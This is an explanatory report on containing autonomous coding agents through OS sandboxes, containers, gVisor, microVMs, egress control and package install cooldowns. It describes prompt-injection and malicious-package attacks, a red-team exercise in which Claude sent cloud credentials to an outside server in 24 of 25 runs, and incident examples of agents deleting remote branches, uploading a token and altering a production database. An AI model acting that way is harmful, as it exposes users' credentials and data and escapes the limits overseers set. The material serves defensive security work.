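# Sandboxing, egress control and install cooldowns for autonomous coding agents

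## Coding agents in software pipelines and the ways they are compromised

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code, runs commands and installs software to complete a task. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and a program called the harness runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an edit or a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex work this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

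Coding agents work inside pipelines, the automated steps that fetch, build, test and release software, often without anyone approving each action. An attacker who gains influence over an agent or a package it installs can use whatever access the agent has. Three controls limit the damage. Isolation runs the agent inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary around a running program. Egress control restricts which outside destinations the program may connect to. An install cooldown sets how old a package version must be before a tool will adopt it. Software outside the model enforces all three, so none relies on the model's judgement.

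### Packages, versions and install scripts

Almost every software project reuses packages that other people have written. The project lists them in a file called a manifest, such as package.json, and a package manager downloads them from a public server called a registry. JavaScript projects mostly use the npm registry, through a package manager also named npm. Python projects use PyPI.

GitHub's help page *About the dependency graph* distinguishes direct dependencies, which a project names itself, from indirect or "transitive" ones, which are included because another package needs them. Indirect dependencies add up, and 26% of the GitHub repositories studied in *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) had at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies in total.

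A version normally has three numbers, as in 1.0.4. Fixes raise the last number, new features the middle one, and incompatible changes the first. Manifests often give a range instead of a single version. In npm's notation, ~1.0.4 accepts later fixes and ^1.0.4 also accepts new features, so a project with the second form can move to 1.3.0 without an edit to the manifest. npm also writes a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the tree. According to npm's *package-lock.json* page, later installs then produce an identical tree even if newer versions have appeared. But updating a library changes the lockfile and brings in new code. Pinning exact versions in the manifest has limited effect, because each of those packages still declares ranges for its own dependencies. For projects with 498 or more dependencies, He et al. found this kind of pinning futile against malicious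 updates, and sometimes harmful.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they enter the project). Of these, 45% added a package and 25.5% moved one to a different version. The version an agent chooses depends largely on whether it writes a version number itself or lets the install command select one. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that never mentioned a package. When the agents typed a version from memory, it was usually out of date. An install command with no version fetches the latest release, and in the npm and PyPI tasks neither agent ever declared an outdated version. Sharma and colleagues regard this as good practice because new releases carry security fixes, but it can also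 make an agent one of the first users of a release that hardly anyone has examined.

Some packages carry an install script, which runs automatically on the machine installing them, for example to compile a component. For years npm ran these scripts for every direct and indirect dependency. GitHub, which owns npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Under npm 12, a dependency's scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them. A developer reviews the pending scripts, and npm writes the approvals into package.json, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The blogger Robert checked the registry's timestamps and found that npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026, eighteen months after pnpm, a rival package manager, made the same change.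 Neither change affects a package's ordinary code, which still runs as soon as the project loads it.

### An ordinary job and what the agent can touch

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a web service to a newer version of its date-handling library. Real jobs are similar. Since April 2026, users of Dependabot, GitHub's service for spotting vulnerable dependencies, have been able to assign an alert to an agent, which studies it, opens a draft pull request and tries to fix any tests that the update breaks (GitHub, *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, 2026). On a machine with no special restrictions, the date library upgrade goes as follows.

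1. The agent reads the request, the manifest and the source code, and probably the library's release notes and a web page or two about upgrading. It can open any file that the developer's account can open, inside the project or outside it. Some of the text now in its input comes from strangers.
2. It runs an install command. The package manager asks the registry which versions exist, picks one, downloads it along with any new indirect dependencies, and updates the lockfile. This takes a connection to the registry, but the rest of the internet is open as well.
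3. Any install scripts that the project allows now run as ordinary programs under the same account. They can use the same files, credentials and network connection as the agent.
4. The agent runs the tests, which load the new library and execute its code. Tests often need a database or some other service, so passwords for those may be within reach too. If a test fails, the agent edits the code and tries again.
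5. The agent opens a pull request, for which it needs a credential that can write to the repository. The pull request typically starts the pipeline, which downloads the packages again and builds and tests the project on another machine. In some projects that machine also holds the keys for publishing releases.

A compromised agent's reach is the set of files, credentials, machines and network destinations it can affect. In pipelines, this reach is wide by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in a run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, shares one trust domain, where access tokens sit in settings and files that every process on the machine can read and an agent can send requests to any host. This arrangement suits fixed scripts, whose behavior is known in advance. But an agent decides what to do during the run, partly based on text it has just read, and GitHub's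 engineers conclude that pipelines should not trust agents by default.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by source. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless, such as telling the agent to skip an annoying check or to run a destructive command the user does not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, meaning a harmful action that nobody asked for. The third is outside attackers, who work through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses.

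Models can misbehave without any hostile aim. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's internal incident log, most of which show a model trying too hard. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic observes that better models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

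Outside attackers can compromise a coding agent during ordinary work in two main ways. One is prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that gets it to follow someone else's instructions. It works because the developer's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and the model has to infer which has authority. The attacker doesn't need access to the machine and only has to put the text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a public issue on the repository. GitHub warns that an agent steered this way could look for credentials and send them to an outside server or post them in a public comment or pull request.

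The other route is a malicious release, a package version that contains harmful code. The package may be new, or it may be a trusted one that an attacker has taken over. A new package can exploit a weakness peculiar to language models, which sometimes invent plausible package names. Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent to install it. The takeover of a trusted package is harder to defend against, because the agent in the date-library job does everything right and still installs the harmful version.

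The two routes differ in the part the model plays. Prompt injection has to change the model's decisions, so a model that resists manipulation is a defence against it. Code in a malicious release runs as a program, and the model plays no part once it has started. A check on the install command may not help either. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, the default rules explicitly allowed the agent to install packages already named in the project's manifest. That rule is sensible, since blocking routine installs would make the agent useless, but the same command can install a malicious version of a familiar package. Attackers can also combine the routes. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which doctored setup instructions steered agents towards misspelled package names and untrusted registries.

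### Supervising actions and limiting what is possible

The most familiar safeguard is human supervision. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reported from its usage data that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more, a pattern usually called approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

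A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. For a more direct test, described in the same article, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for the automated reviewer that it wanted to make the default. But an independent survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues points the same way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Of all respondents,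 36% said they often approved access to the internet and outside services this way. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without a close look more often than those who had not.

Besides causing fatigue, approval prompts often give the reviewer little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, install a package or run the tests looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script, package or tests contain. Adding more prompts can make matters worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers five hundred actions a day to a human can be less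 safe than one that refers five, because it uses up the human attention it depends on.

In Anthropic's experiment, the model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, however long the session had run. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, an earlier version let 17% through, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Resistance to prompt injection has also improved. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt. In a later outside test of newer Claude models with auto mode switched on, none of 720 attempts worked. That is a strong result, but the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model. Even a 0.1% rate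 means about one success for every thousand agents that read the same planted text, and the attacker decides how widely to plant it.

In other attacks, the model has nothing suspicious to notice. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, defences that check whether an action matches the user's wishes had no basis for blocking it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, either a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or a network rule that blocked the connection.

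Limits of this kind restrict what an agent can do, whatever its reasons. An operating system that blocks access to a file does so whether the request comes from a careless user, an overeager model or a hostile package. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox bounds the reach of a freely acting agent only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. Limits also do not prevent harmful actions that fall within what they permit, so supervision and a well-trained model are still needed.

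In the date-library job, the three controls act at different moments. The cooldown acts before the download, when the package manager looks up the available versions and skips any that are too new. If others expose a malicious release during the wait, its code never reaches the machine. Isolation acts while code runs, from the install scripts to the tests, and confines that code to the files and credentials inside the sandbox. Egress control acts when something in the sandbox tries to connect, and blocks any destination the rules do not permit. A cooldown does little against prompt injection, which may not involve a package. Isolation and egress control apply to both malicious packages and prompt injection, because they restrict access to files and connections whatever the reason for the request.

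## Operating-system sandboxes and containers

The way to sandbox the date-library job with the least overhead is to use features the operating system already has. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls memory, disks, network hardware and every running program, or process. An ordinary process can do calculations on its own, but to open a file, start another program or send data, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, then does the work or returns an error. Malicious install scripts depend on system calls just as legitimate ones do.

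By default, a process's permissions depend mostly on the user account running it, so an install script that a developer runs can read their keys. A sandbox makes the kernel apply tighter rules to particular processes.

### How the kernel restricts a process

Linux has several kinds of restriction, and most sandboxes combine them. Namespaces control what a process sees, for example by giving it its own view of the file system or a private network with no connection to the outside. Control groups limit its use of resources such as processor time and memory, so a runaway test can't stall the machine. Linux also splits the administrator's powers into separate privileges called capabilities, and a sandbox can drop the ones its program doesn't need.

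A system-call filter, known on Linux as seccomp, checks each call a process makes and rejects the types its rules forbid. This reduces the kernel code a hostile program can reach, but the filter can't read the file name in a request, so it can't allow one file and forbid another. Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts access by path. An ordinary process can use it to permanently give up access to files outside chosen directories. Apple's Seatbelt framework enforces similar restrictions on macOS. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, uses namespaces to give a process a view of the file system in which some directories are read-only and others are missing.

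*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines these controls in one configuration for running agent-written code. The code runs as an ordinary user with every capability dropped and the default system-call filter on. Its main file system is read-only, and it gets at most one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space.

These restrictions slow programs very little, because the kernel already handles each request and only has to add a check. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that confines agent code with Landlock and seccomp and needs no administrator rights. In a test with the Redis database, any slowdown from the filter was no larger than normal variation between runs.

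Choosing the rules is harder. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox that works differently, point out that a system-call filter gives meaningful protection only if someone trims it to the calls one program needs. A filter loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. Narrow filters are hard to write for coding agents because one job can involve a compiler, a web browser, a database and the test suite of an unfamiliar package.

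### Claude Code's sandbox, step by step

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for the shell commands the model runs. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and works on Windows only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux. The sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, so suppose the developer in the date-library job has switched it on.

When the agent runs the install command, Claude Code starts it inside the sandbox, where it can write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any others the developer has added. The command can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the developer has listed them as forbidden. Network connections must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each destination. In the exercise where Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server,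 these defaults would have left the credentials readable and relied on the network check to stop the transfer.

Some files inside the project directory also stay read-only, including Claude Code's settings, the scripts that Git runs automatically and the shell's startup files. If a malicious install script could edit these, it could add commands that another program would later run outside the sandbox. Granting write access to one of these files doesn't lift the protection, and the only way to remove it is to switch off file isolation altogether.

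A package manager runs any install scripts that the project allows, and a script may start a compiler or another program. Each new process inherits the limits of the one that started it, so code can't escape the sandbox by starting another process. Unlike an approval prompt, the sandbox therefore restricts everything that a routine-looking command runs.

If a script tries to write somewhere forbidden, the operating system returns an error such as "Operation not permitted". Claude receives the error in the command's output and may retry the command outside the sandbox. The developer usually has to approve the retry, or the reviewing model does in auto mode. In the mode that skips permission checks, however, the retry runs without approval. An existing rule that allows a command also approves its retry, so a developer who has allowed every `npm run` command has also allowed them all outside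 the sandbox. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a missing component prevents it from starting. Anthropic provides settings that forbid the retry and make Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable.

In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic treats it as a weakness that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

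The tests may need a database that is already running on the developer's machine. On Linux, they can't reach it from inside the sandbox, because a sandboxed command has its own private version of the machine's local network. Anthropic's documented fix is to exclude the test command from the sandbox, but then the tests and the new library they load run with the developer's full access. A test command that starts its own database avoids the problem, because a sandboxed command can reach servers it started itself. Docker, the most widely used container tool, doesn't work inside the sandbox either, and the fix is again to exclude it.

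### Fewer prompts, and what stays outside

Because the sandbox limits what a command can do, Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

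The sandbox also covers only part of a session. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. If a developer uses the sandbox settings to block access to a directory of keys, shell commands can't read it but the built-in Read tool still can. The University of Vermont makes the same distinction in its guide to Claude Code's controls, and recommends a centrally managed permission rule for any path Claude should never access.

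MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox. An MCP server is a program that connects the agent to another tool or service, such as an issue tracker, through the Model Context Protocol. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as a code formatter after each edit. Both can be arbitrary programs, and those on the developer's machine run with the developer's full access. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a hook from a newly downloaded repository ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings.

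For these reasons, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the command sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a boundary, so that the same limits apply to the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks. One option is Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate beta package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to an entire program. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect the settings and scripts of a repository that the agent downloads later. The other options are containers and virtual machines.

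### Containers and the shared kernel

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the system. Container tools such as Docker combine the features described above, giving the processes their own namespaces, setting resource limits through control groups, dropping capabilities and applying a system-call filter. They also supply an image, a bundle of files that the processes see in place of the host's file system.

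Claude Code's command sandbox starts from the developer's real machine and takes access away, so anything the developer forgets to forbid remains readable. A container starts from its image, which leaves out the developer's home directory unless someone connects it. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code, with a firewall that blocks unapproved destinations, and considers this kind of setup suitable for unattended work. Developers can also run the command sandbox inside a container, but bubblewrap can't work normally in a container without special privileges, so Claude Code has to use a weaker mode. Anthropic advises using that mode only when the container itself provides enough isolation.

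A container's main weakness is that it shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. The kernel enforces the container's limits, but it also handles system calls from the code inside. Every call that the filter permits runs kernel code, some of which has bugs. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw that let an ordinary program take control of memory belonging to the system. A program that gains the kernel's powers in this way can ignore namespaces, control groups and filters, because only the kernel enforces them. It can also reach every other container on the machine, which is why *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them. Claude Code's command sandbox has the same weakness because it also relies on the host's kernel.

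The importance of kernel isolation depends on who shares the machine. Malicious code can steal a readable credential without attacking the kernel, so on one developer's laptop it probably matters more which files and network routes the agent can access. Kernel isolation matters more for a company that runs many customers' agents on the same machine, because a single kernel exploit could expose all of them.

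Sandboxes that share a kernel can also slow each other down when nothing is broken. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested this by running one program for 80 minutes and adding a memory-intensive neighbour every ten minutes, up to seven. The program slowed down in an ordinary container and under gVisor as the neighbours competed for the kernel's memory management. Firecracker microVMs, which have their own kernels, were unaffected in this test.

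A process can escape a container without exploiting a kernel flaw if it can send commands to Docker. Docker creates and starts containers through a daemon, a background program on the host that normally has administrator rights and accepts requests through a special file called a socket. Developers sometimes make that socket available inside a container so that an agent can build images or start a test database. But the daemon can give a new container access to any part of the host, so a process that can send it requests in effect controls the machine. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing the socket through Claude Code's sandbox grants access to the host system.

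An agent that needs Docker can have its own daemon. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) run a second Docker daemon inside a gVisor sandbox for the agent to use. This daemon still has administrator rights, but only within the sandbox.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor is an intermediate design between an ordinary container and a virtual machine. It works with the usual container tools but puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry reimplements much of Linux in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. To the host, it is just another ordinary process.

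When a program in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. If the program requests its own process ID, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and returns it without contacting the host. Unlike a system-call filter, which lets permitted calls through to the host kernel, gVisor passes none through directly.

The Sentry still makes a limited set of system calls of its own to the host, for jobs such as timing and coordinating processes, and exchanges network packets with the host through a virtual network device. For files, it relies on a helper process called the Gofer, which originally opened each file on its behalf. By default, current versions let the Sentry open files itself within directories that the Gofer has handed over. According to gVisor (2023), this change made one common file operation more than twice as fast, but the Sentry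 now makes more kinds of request to the host.

The Sentry runs inside namespaces and a strict system-call filter. To break out, an attacker would normally have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. gVisor doesn't stop attacks that exploit the processor's design, and it relies on the host's control groups to keep a program from using up memory. Malicious code inside the sandbox can still use any file or connection the sandbox has been given. Anthropic runs code in gVisor for its chat product, claude.ai, and reports that gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across its products, but that software it built around such tools has failed.

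### What gVisor costs

gVisor's effect on speed depends on how often a program makes system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports measurements from AI agents in healthcare. Opening a network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Reading files in sequence was about 20–40% slower, but those agents seldom had to wait for files.

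Coding agents often install packages and compile code, which involves large numbers of small file operations. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) describes compilation as highly dependent on system calls. In an undated test by the engineer Zujkowski, reported in *Sandboxing Untrusted Containers with gVisor*, building the Linux kernel took 8 minutes 32 seconds in an ordinary container and 11 minutes 47 seconds under gVisor, or 38% longer. Both times include downloading the source code, so the test gives only a rough idea of how much gVisor slows compilation.

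Many of the gVisor performance figures in circulation are too old to settle the matter. Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 study in which system calls were 2 to 11 times slower under gVisor, but in 2023 gVisor introduced Systrap, a faster way of intercepting calls. The project's own *Performance Guide* is also out of date. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) told the project's mailing list in August that gVisor was outperforming ordinary containers five- or sixfold on a disk test. Zach Koopmans, replying for the project, thought something must be wrong with the test, but also said the guide's figures were about six years old and predated Systrap.

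gVisor can also cause compatibility problems, because programs in the sandbox can't use Linux features that the Sentry lacks. The best recent evidence comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding tasks. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers, a difference of about 1,200 tasks. After Tencent's engineers fixed the causes, the gVisor figure rose to 86.91%, effectively level with ordinary containers.

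This large test on relevant work shows that most coding jobs run normally under gVisor. But the engineers fixed problems they had found in these same tasks, so the final figure probably makes gVisor look slightly more compatible than it is. The earlier gap of 1.6 percentage points may better predict results on projects outside the test. The failures were concentrated in a few projects, so most teams would notice nothing, but some might see much of their test suite fail.

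Some of the failures came from missing system calls or from small differences in how gVisor measures time. Others came from faults in the projects' own build steps, which slower system calls triggered more often. One gVisor bug caused the terminal session manager tmux to use 96.6% of a processor core while nearly idle. Networking can also need changes. Perot and Chen had to assign fixed addresses to a group of containers because Docker's usual way of naming them didn't work under gVisor.

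In the date-library job, the agent edits the code when a test fails, so if an incompatibility with gVisor caused the failure, the agent may change code that was correct. About 13% of Tencent's tasks failed in ordinary containers too, so a failure under gVisor doesn't by itself show that gVisor caused it. Tencent ran each task in both environments to find out which failures came from gVisor, and a team adopting gVisor can do the same with its own test suite before it lets an agent act on the results.

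## MicroVMs: a separate kernel for each agent

gVisor's compatibility problems come from reimplementing Linux, and a virtual machine avoids most of them by running a real Linux kernel. A virtual machine is a computer simulated on another computer, with a kernel, memory and disk of its own. The real machine is the host, and the system inside the virtual one is the guest. In the date-library job, the package manager, the install scripts and the tests would all make their system calls to the guest's kernel. A malicious script that exploited a flaw in that kernel would control the guest, but it would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the rest of the developer's computer.

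### How the processor separates guest and host

Most modern processors have built-in support for virtual machines, and the software that uses it is called a hypervisor. Linux's hypervisor, KVM, is part of the host's kernel. It switches the processor into a guest mode, in which the guest's kernel and programs run directly on the chip at close to normal speed. Whenever the guest uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table that the host controls, so the guest can't read or change memory that the host hasn't assigned to it.

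A guest also needs a disk and usually a network connection. A program on the host called the virtual machine monitor emulates these devices, imitating their behaviour in software. When an install script reads a file, the following happens.

1. The script makes a system call to the guest's kernel, which checks permissions and works out which blocks of the disk hold the file.
2. The guest's kernel asks its disk for those blocks. Because the disk is emulated, the processor interrupts the guest and hands control to KVM, which alerts the monitor.
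3. The monitor reads the blocks from a large file on the host that stores the guest's whole disk, and copies them into the guest's memory.
4. The guest's kernel passes the data to the script.

Whereas a container would pass the script's system call to the host's kernel, here that kernel only handles the monitor's request to read part of one file. This leaves KVM, the emulated devices and the processor as the script's ways to attack the host.

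Every emulated device is host software that processes data from a possibly hostile guest, and a bug in it could let the guest escape. General-purpose monitors such as QEMU can emulate many devices, including displays, sound cards and obsolete hardware, so they can run almost any operating system. A coding agent needs very few of these devices. A microVM is a small virtual machine whose monitor emulates only those few, which leaves less code to attack. It also starts faster because the guest has less hardware to detect and set up.

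### Firecracker's short list of devices

Amazon Web Services created Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on shared machines. Its engineers wanted to separate customers with virtual machines that start faster and use less memory than ordinary ones, and they described the design in a 2020 paper. Firecracker uses KVM and runs one monitor process for each microVM. It emulates little beyond disks, a network card, a text console, a keyboard controller used only to shut the guest down, and a vsock device.

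*Tracekit Box* runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest and host communicate only over vsock, a direct channel that lets programs on either side exchange data through numbered ports, without network addresses. One port carries commands from the host to the guest, another carries the guest's web requests to a proxy on the host, and a third delivers settings at start-up. An agent with administrator rights in the guest could switch off a firewall that imposed similar limits there, but it can't give itself a network card that the host hasn't provided.

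Firecracker also limits the damage if an attacker takes over the monitor. A filter restricts which system calls the monitor can make to the host's kernel, and a companion program called the jailer can confine the monitor further with namespaces and control groups. The first version of Tracekit Box uses the filter but not the jailer.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured how much of the host's kernel different sandboxes use. They installed five products with default settings on the same type of Linux server, ran a small Python data-analysis program 100 times in each, and counted the different kinds of system call that each product's software made to the host.

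| Isolation and product | Kinds of system call made to the host | Filter on those calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor microVM (Arrakis) | 8 | On 32 of 33 threads |
| Firecracker microVM (E2B) | 13 | On all threads, permitting 55 kinds |
| libkrun microVM (Microsandbox) | 25 | None |
| gVisor | 41 | On all threads, permitting 84 kinds |
| Ordinary container (Daytona) | 62 | None |

These results support the main argument for microVMs, since all three used fewer kinds of system call than gVisor or the container. But they also show how much microVMs differ. An attacker who took over Microsandbox's monitor would face no system-call filter, whereas gVisor filters every thread. Using few system calls also doesn't prove that the code behind them is sound. Of the five products, gVisor had the strongest record of fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input), and none of the microVMs had a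 continuous public fuzzing programme. libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no developer fuzzing or academic study of it, so they treat its security as unmeasured. They decline to rank the products overall.

### A private Docker daemon for each agent

An agent that can command the host's Docker daemon effectively controls the host, and running Docker inside an ordinary container isn't much safer. Kaiser (2026), in *Podman, MicroVMs Or The Cloud*, notes that the official add-on for running Docker inside a development container requires privileged mode, which removes much of the container's isolation. Malicious code could then take over the host and bypass the container's file and network restrictions.

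Docker released its own solution, Docker Sandboxes, in April 2026. According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), each sandbox is a microVM with its own kernel and its own Docker daemon. The agent uses this daemon to build images and start containers, which stay inside the virtual machine. In the date-library job, the agent could start a test database in a container without access to the host's Docker. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't allow this.

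Firecracker runs only on Linux, but many developers use Macs or Windows, so Docker wrote a new monitor that works with the hypervisor built into each system. Docker promises the same isolation on all three. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux developers maintain their hypervisors separately, though, so a flaw in one may expose only that system's users. The product isn't open source, so outsiders can't readily check the new monitor's code.

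According to Docker's *Architecture* documentation, a sandbox persists until the user removes it. Stopping the agent leaves its packages and files in place, which avoids repeating the setup but also preserves any malicious release the agent installed. Tracekit Box starts a new virtual machine for each job and keeps changes made outside the project only in memory, so they disappear when the job ends. For an agent that regularly installs unfamiliar packages, a fresh machine is probably worth the extra setup time.

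Mac users also have an open-source option, SideKernel (Prasakis, 2026). Prasakis built it after asking developers why they avoided sandboxes. Fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Their complaints included difficult setup and awkward file sharing. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and treats the answers as anecdotal.

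Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do a particular task. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel scored highest. The scores are weak evidence of security because the tests cover convenience, and Prasakis designed one of the products he tested. But convenience matters, because even a strong sandbox can't protect a developer who runs the agent outside it.

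Buyers can't tell from a product's name what kind of boundary a sandbox has. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a November comparison from the security company Kudelski, covers four products. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs, while nono relies on Seatbelt and Landlock and so shares the host's kernel. NVIDIA's OpenShell mainly controls what an agent can send out. A buyer needs to know which threat each product addresses before comparing features.

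### What the designs assume about the agent

SideKernel's threat model assumes that the agent is an adversary with full control inside the sandbox, whether prompt injection or the model's own mistake made it hostile. Prasakis separates two boundaries that the sandbox must enforce. The first protects the host's programs and files from the guest. The second, between the guest and outside networks, must stop the agent from sending data out or attacking other machines. Even a virtual machine that fully enforces the first boundary can leave the second unprotected if its network connection is unrestricted.

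*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, November 2026) makes the same assumption about the agent. It presents KVM-Agent, an open-source setup that runs coding agents in a full Ubuntu virtual machine with a desktop. KVM provides the virtualization, QEMU emulates the devices, and libvirt configures and starts the machine. The agent has unrestricted administrator rights inside the guest, so it can install a compiler or repair a broken system package without asking. Nagashima accepts that an attacker may take over the entire guest, and recommends a separate virtual machine for each project to limit what the attacker could find.

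Nagashima also lists what has to work for the boundary to hold, including the physical machine and its firmware, the host's kernel, KVM, QEMU, libvirt and the tools that manage them. A serious flaw in any of these could let the guest reach the host. Side channels are another risk because they reveal information through effects such as timing, even when the normal access controls work.

By default, KVM-Agent uses a firewall inside the guest to block connections to other devices on the local network. Nagashima acknowledges that an agent with administrator rights can remove that firewall. A rule that must still hold after the guest is compromised has to be enforced outside the virtual machine, for example on the host.

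Anthropic applied this principle in Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that also runs code. Few Cowork users could judge whether a shell command was safe, so Anthropic wanted a fixed boundary that didn't depend on user approvals. It put the agent in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and shared only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms. Two work from outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained administrator rights in the guest. The other four depend on the guest's kernel, and Anthropic kept them simple because the outer two provide most of the protection.

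### Why Cowork's agent loop moved out

At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that sends requests to the model and carries out its actions. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork then had no outside process that could exempt a command from the sandbox.

However, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the file and web tools now keep working when the virtual machine is unavailable, and only shell commands and code execution stop.

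Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls what the agent's code can access. This is a good argument when the threat is a malicious package, whose code still runs inside the virtual machine, but a weaker one when the threat is prompt injection. The loop on the host can read and write files in connected folders and fetch web pages, and Cowork's own permission system, rather than the hypervisor, limits these actions. A manipulated model could misuse whatever that system allows without running any code in the virtual machine.

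Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host. The servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to it sometimes broke them, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine no longer protects the host from a malicious server.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three sandbox servers that also run an agent's code while the agent stays outside, and they work with Claude Code and Codex. The agent sends each piece of code to the sandbox and gets the result back. The sandbox protects the host only if the agent sends its code there, so a team using this design also has to disable or restrict any built-in tool that runs commands on the host.

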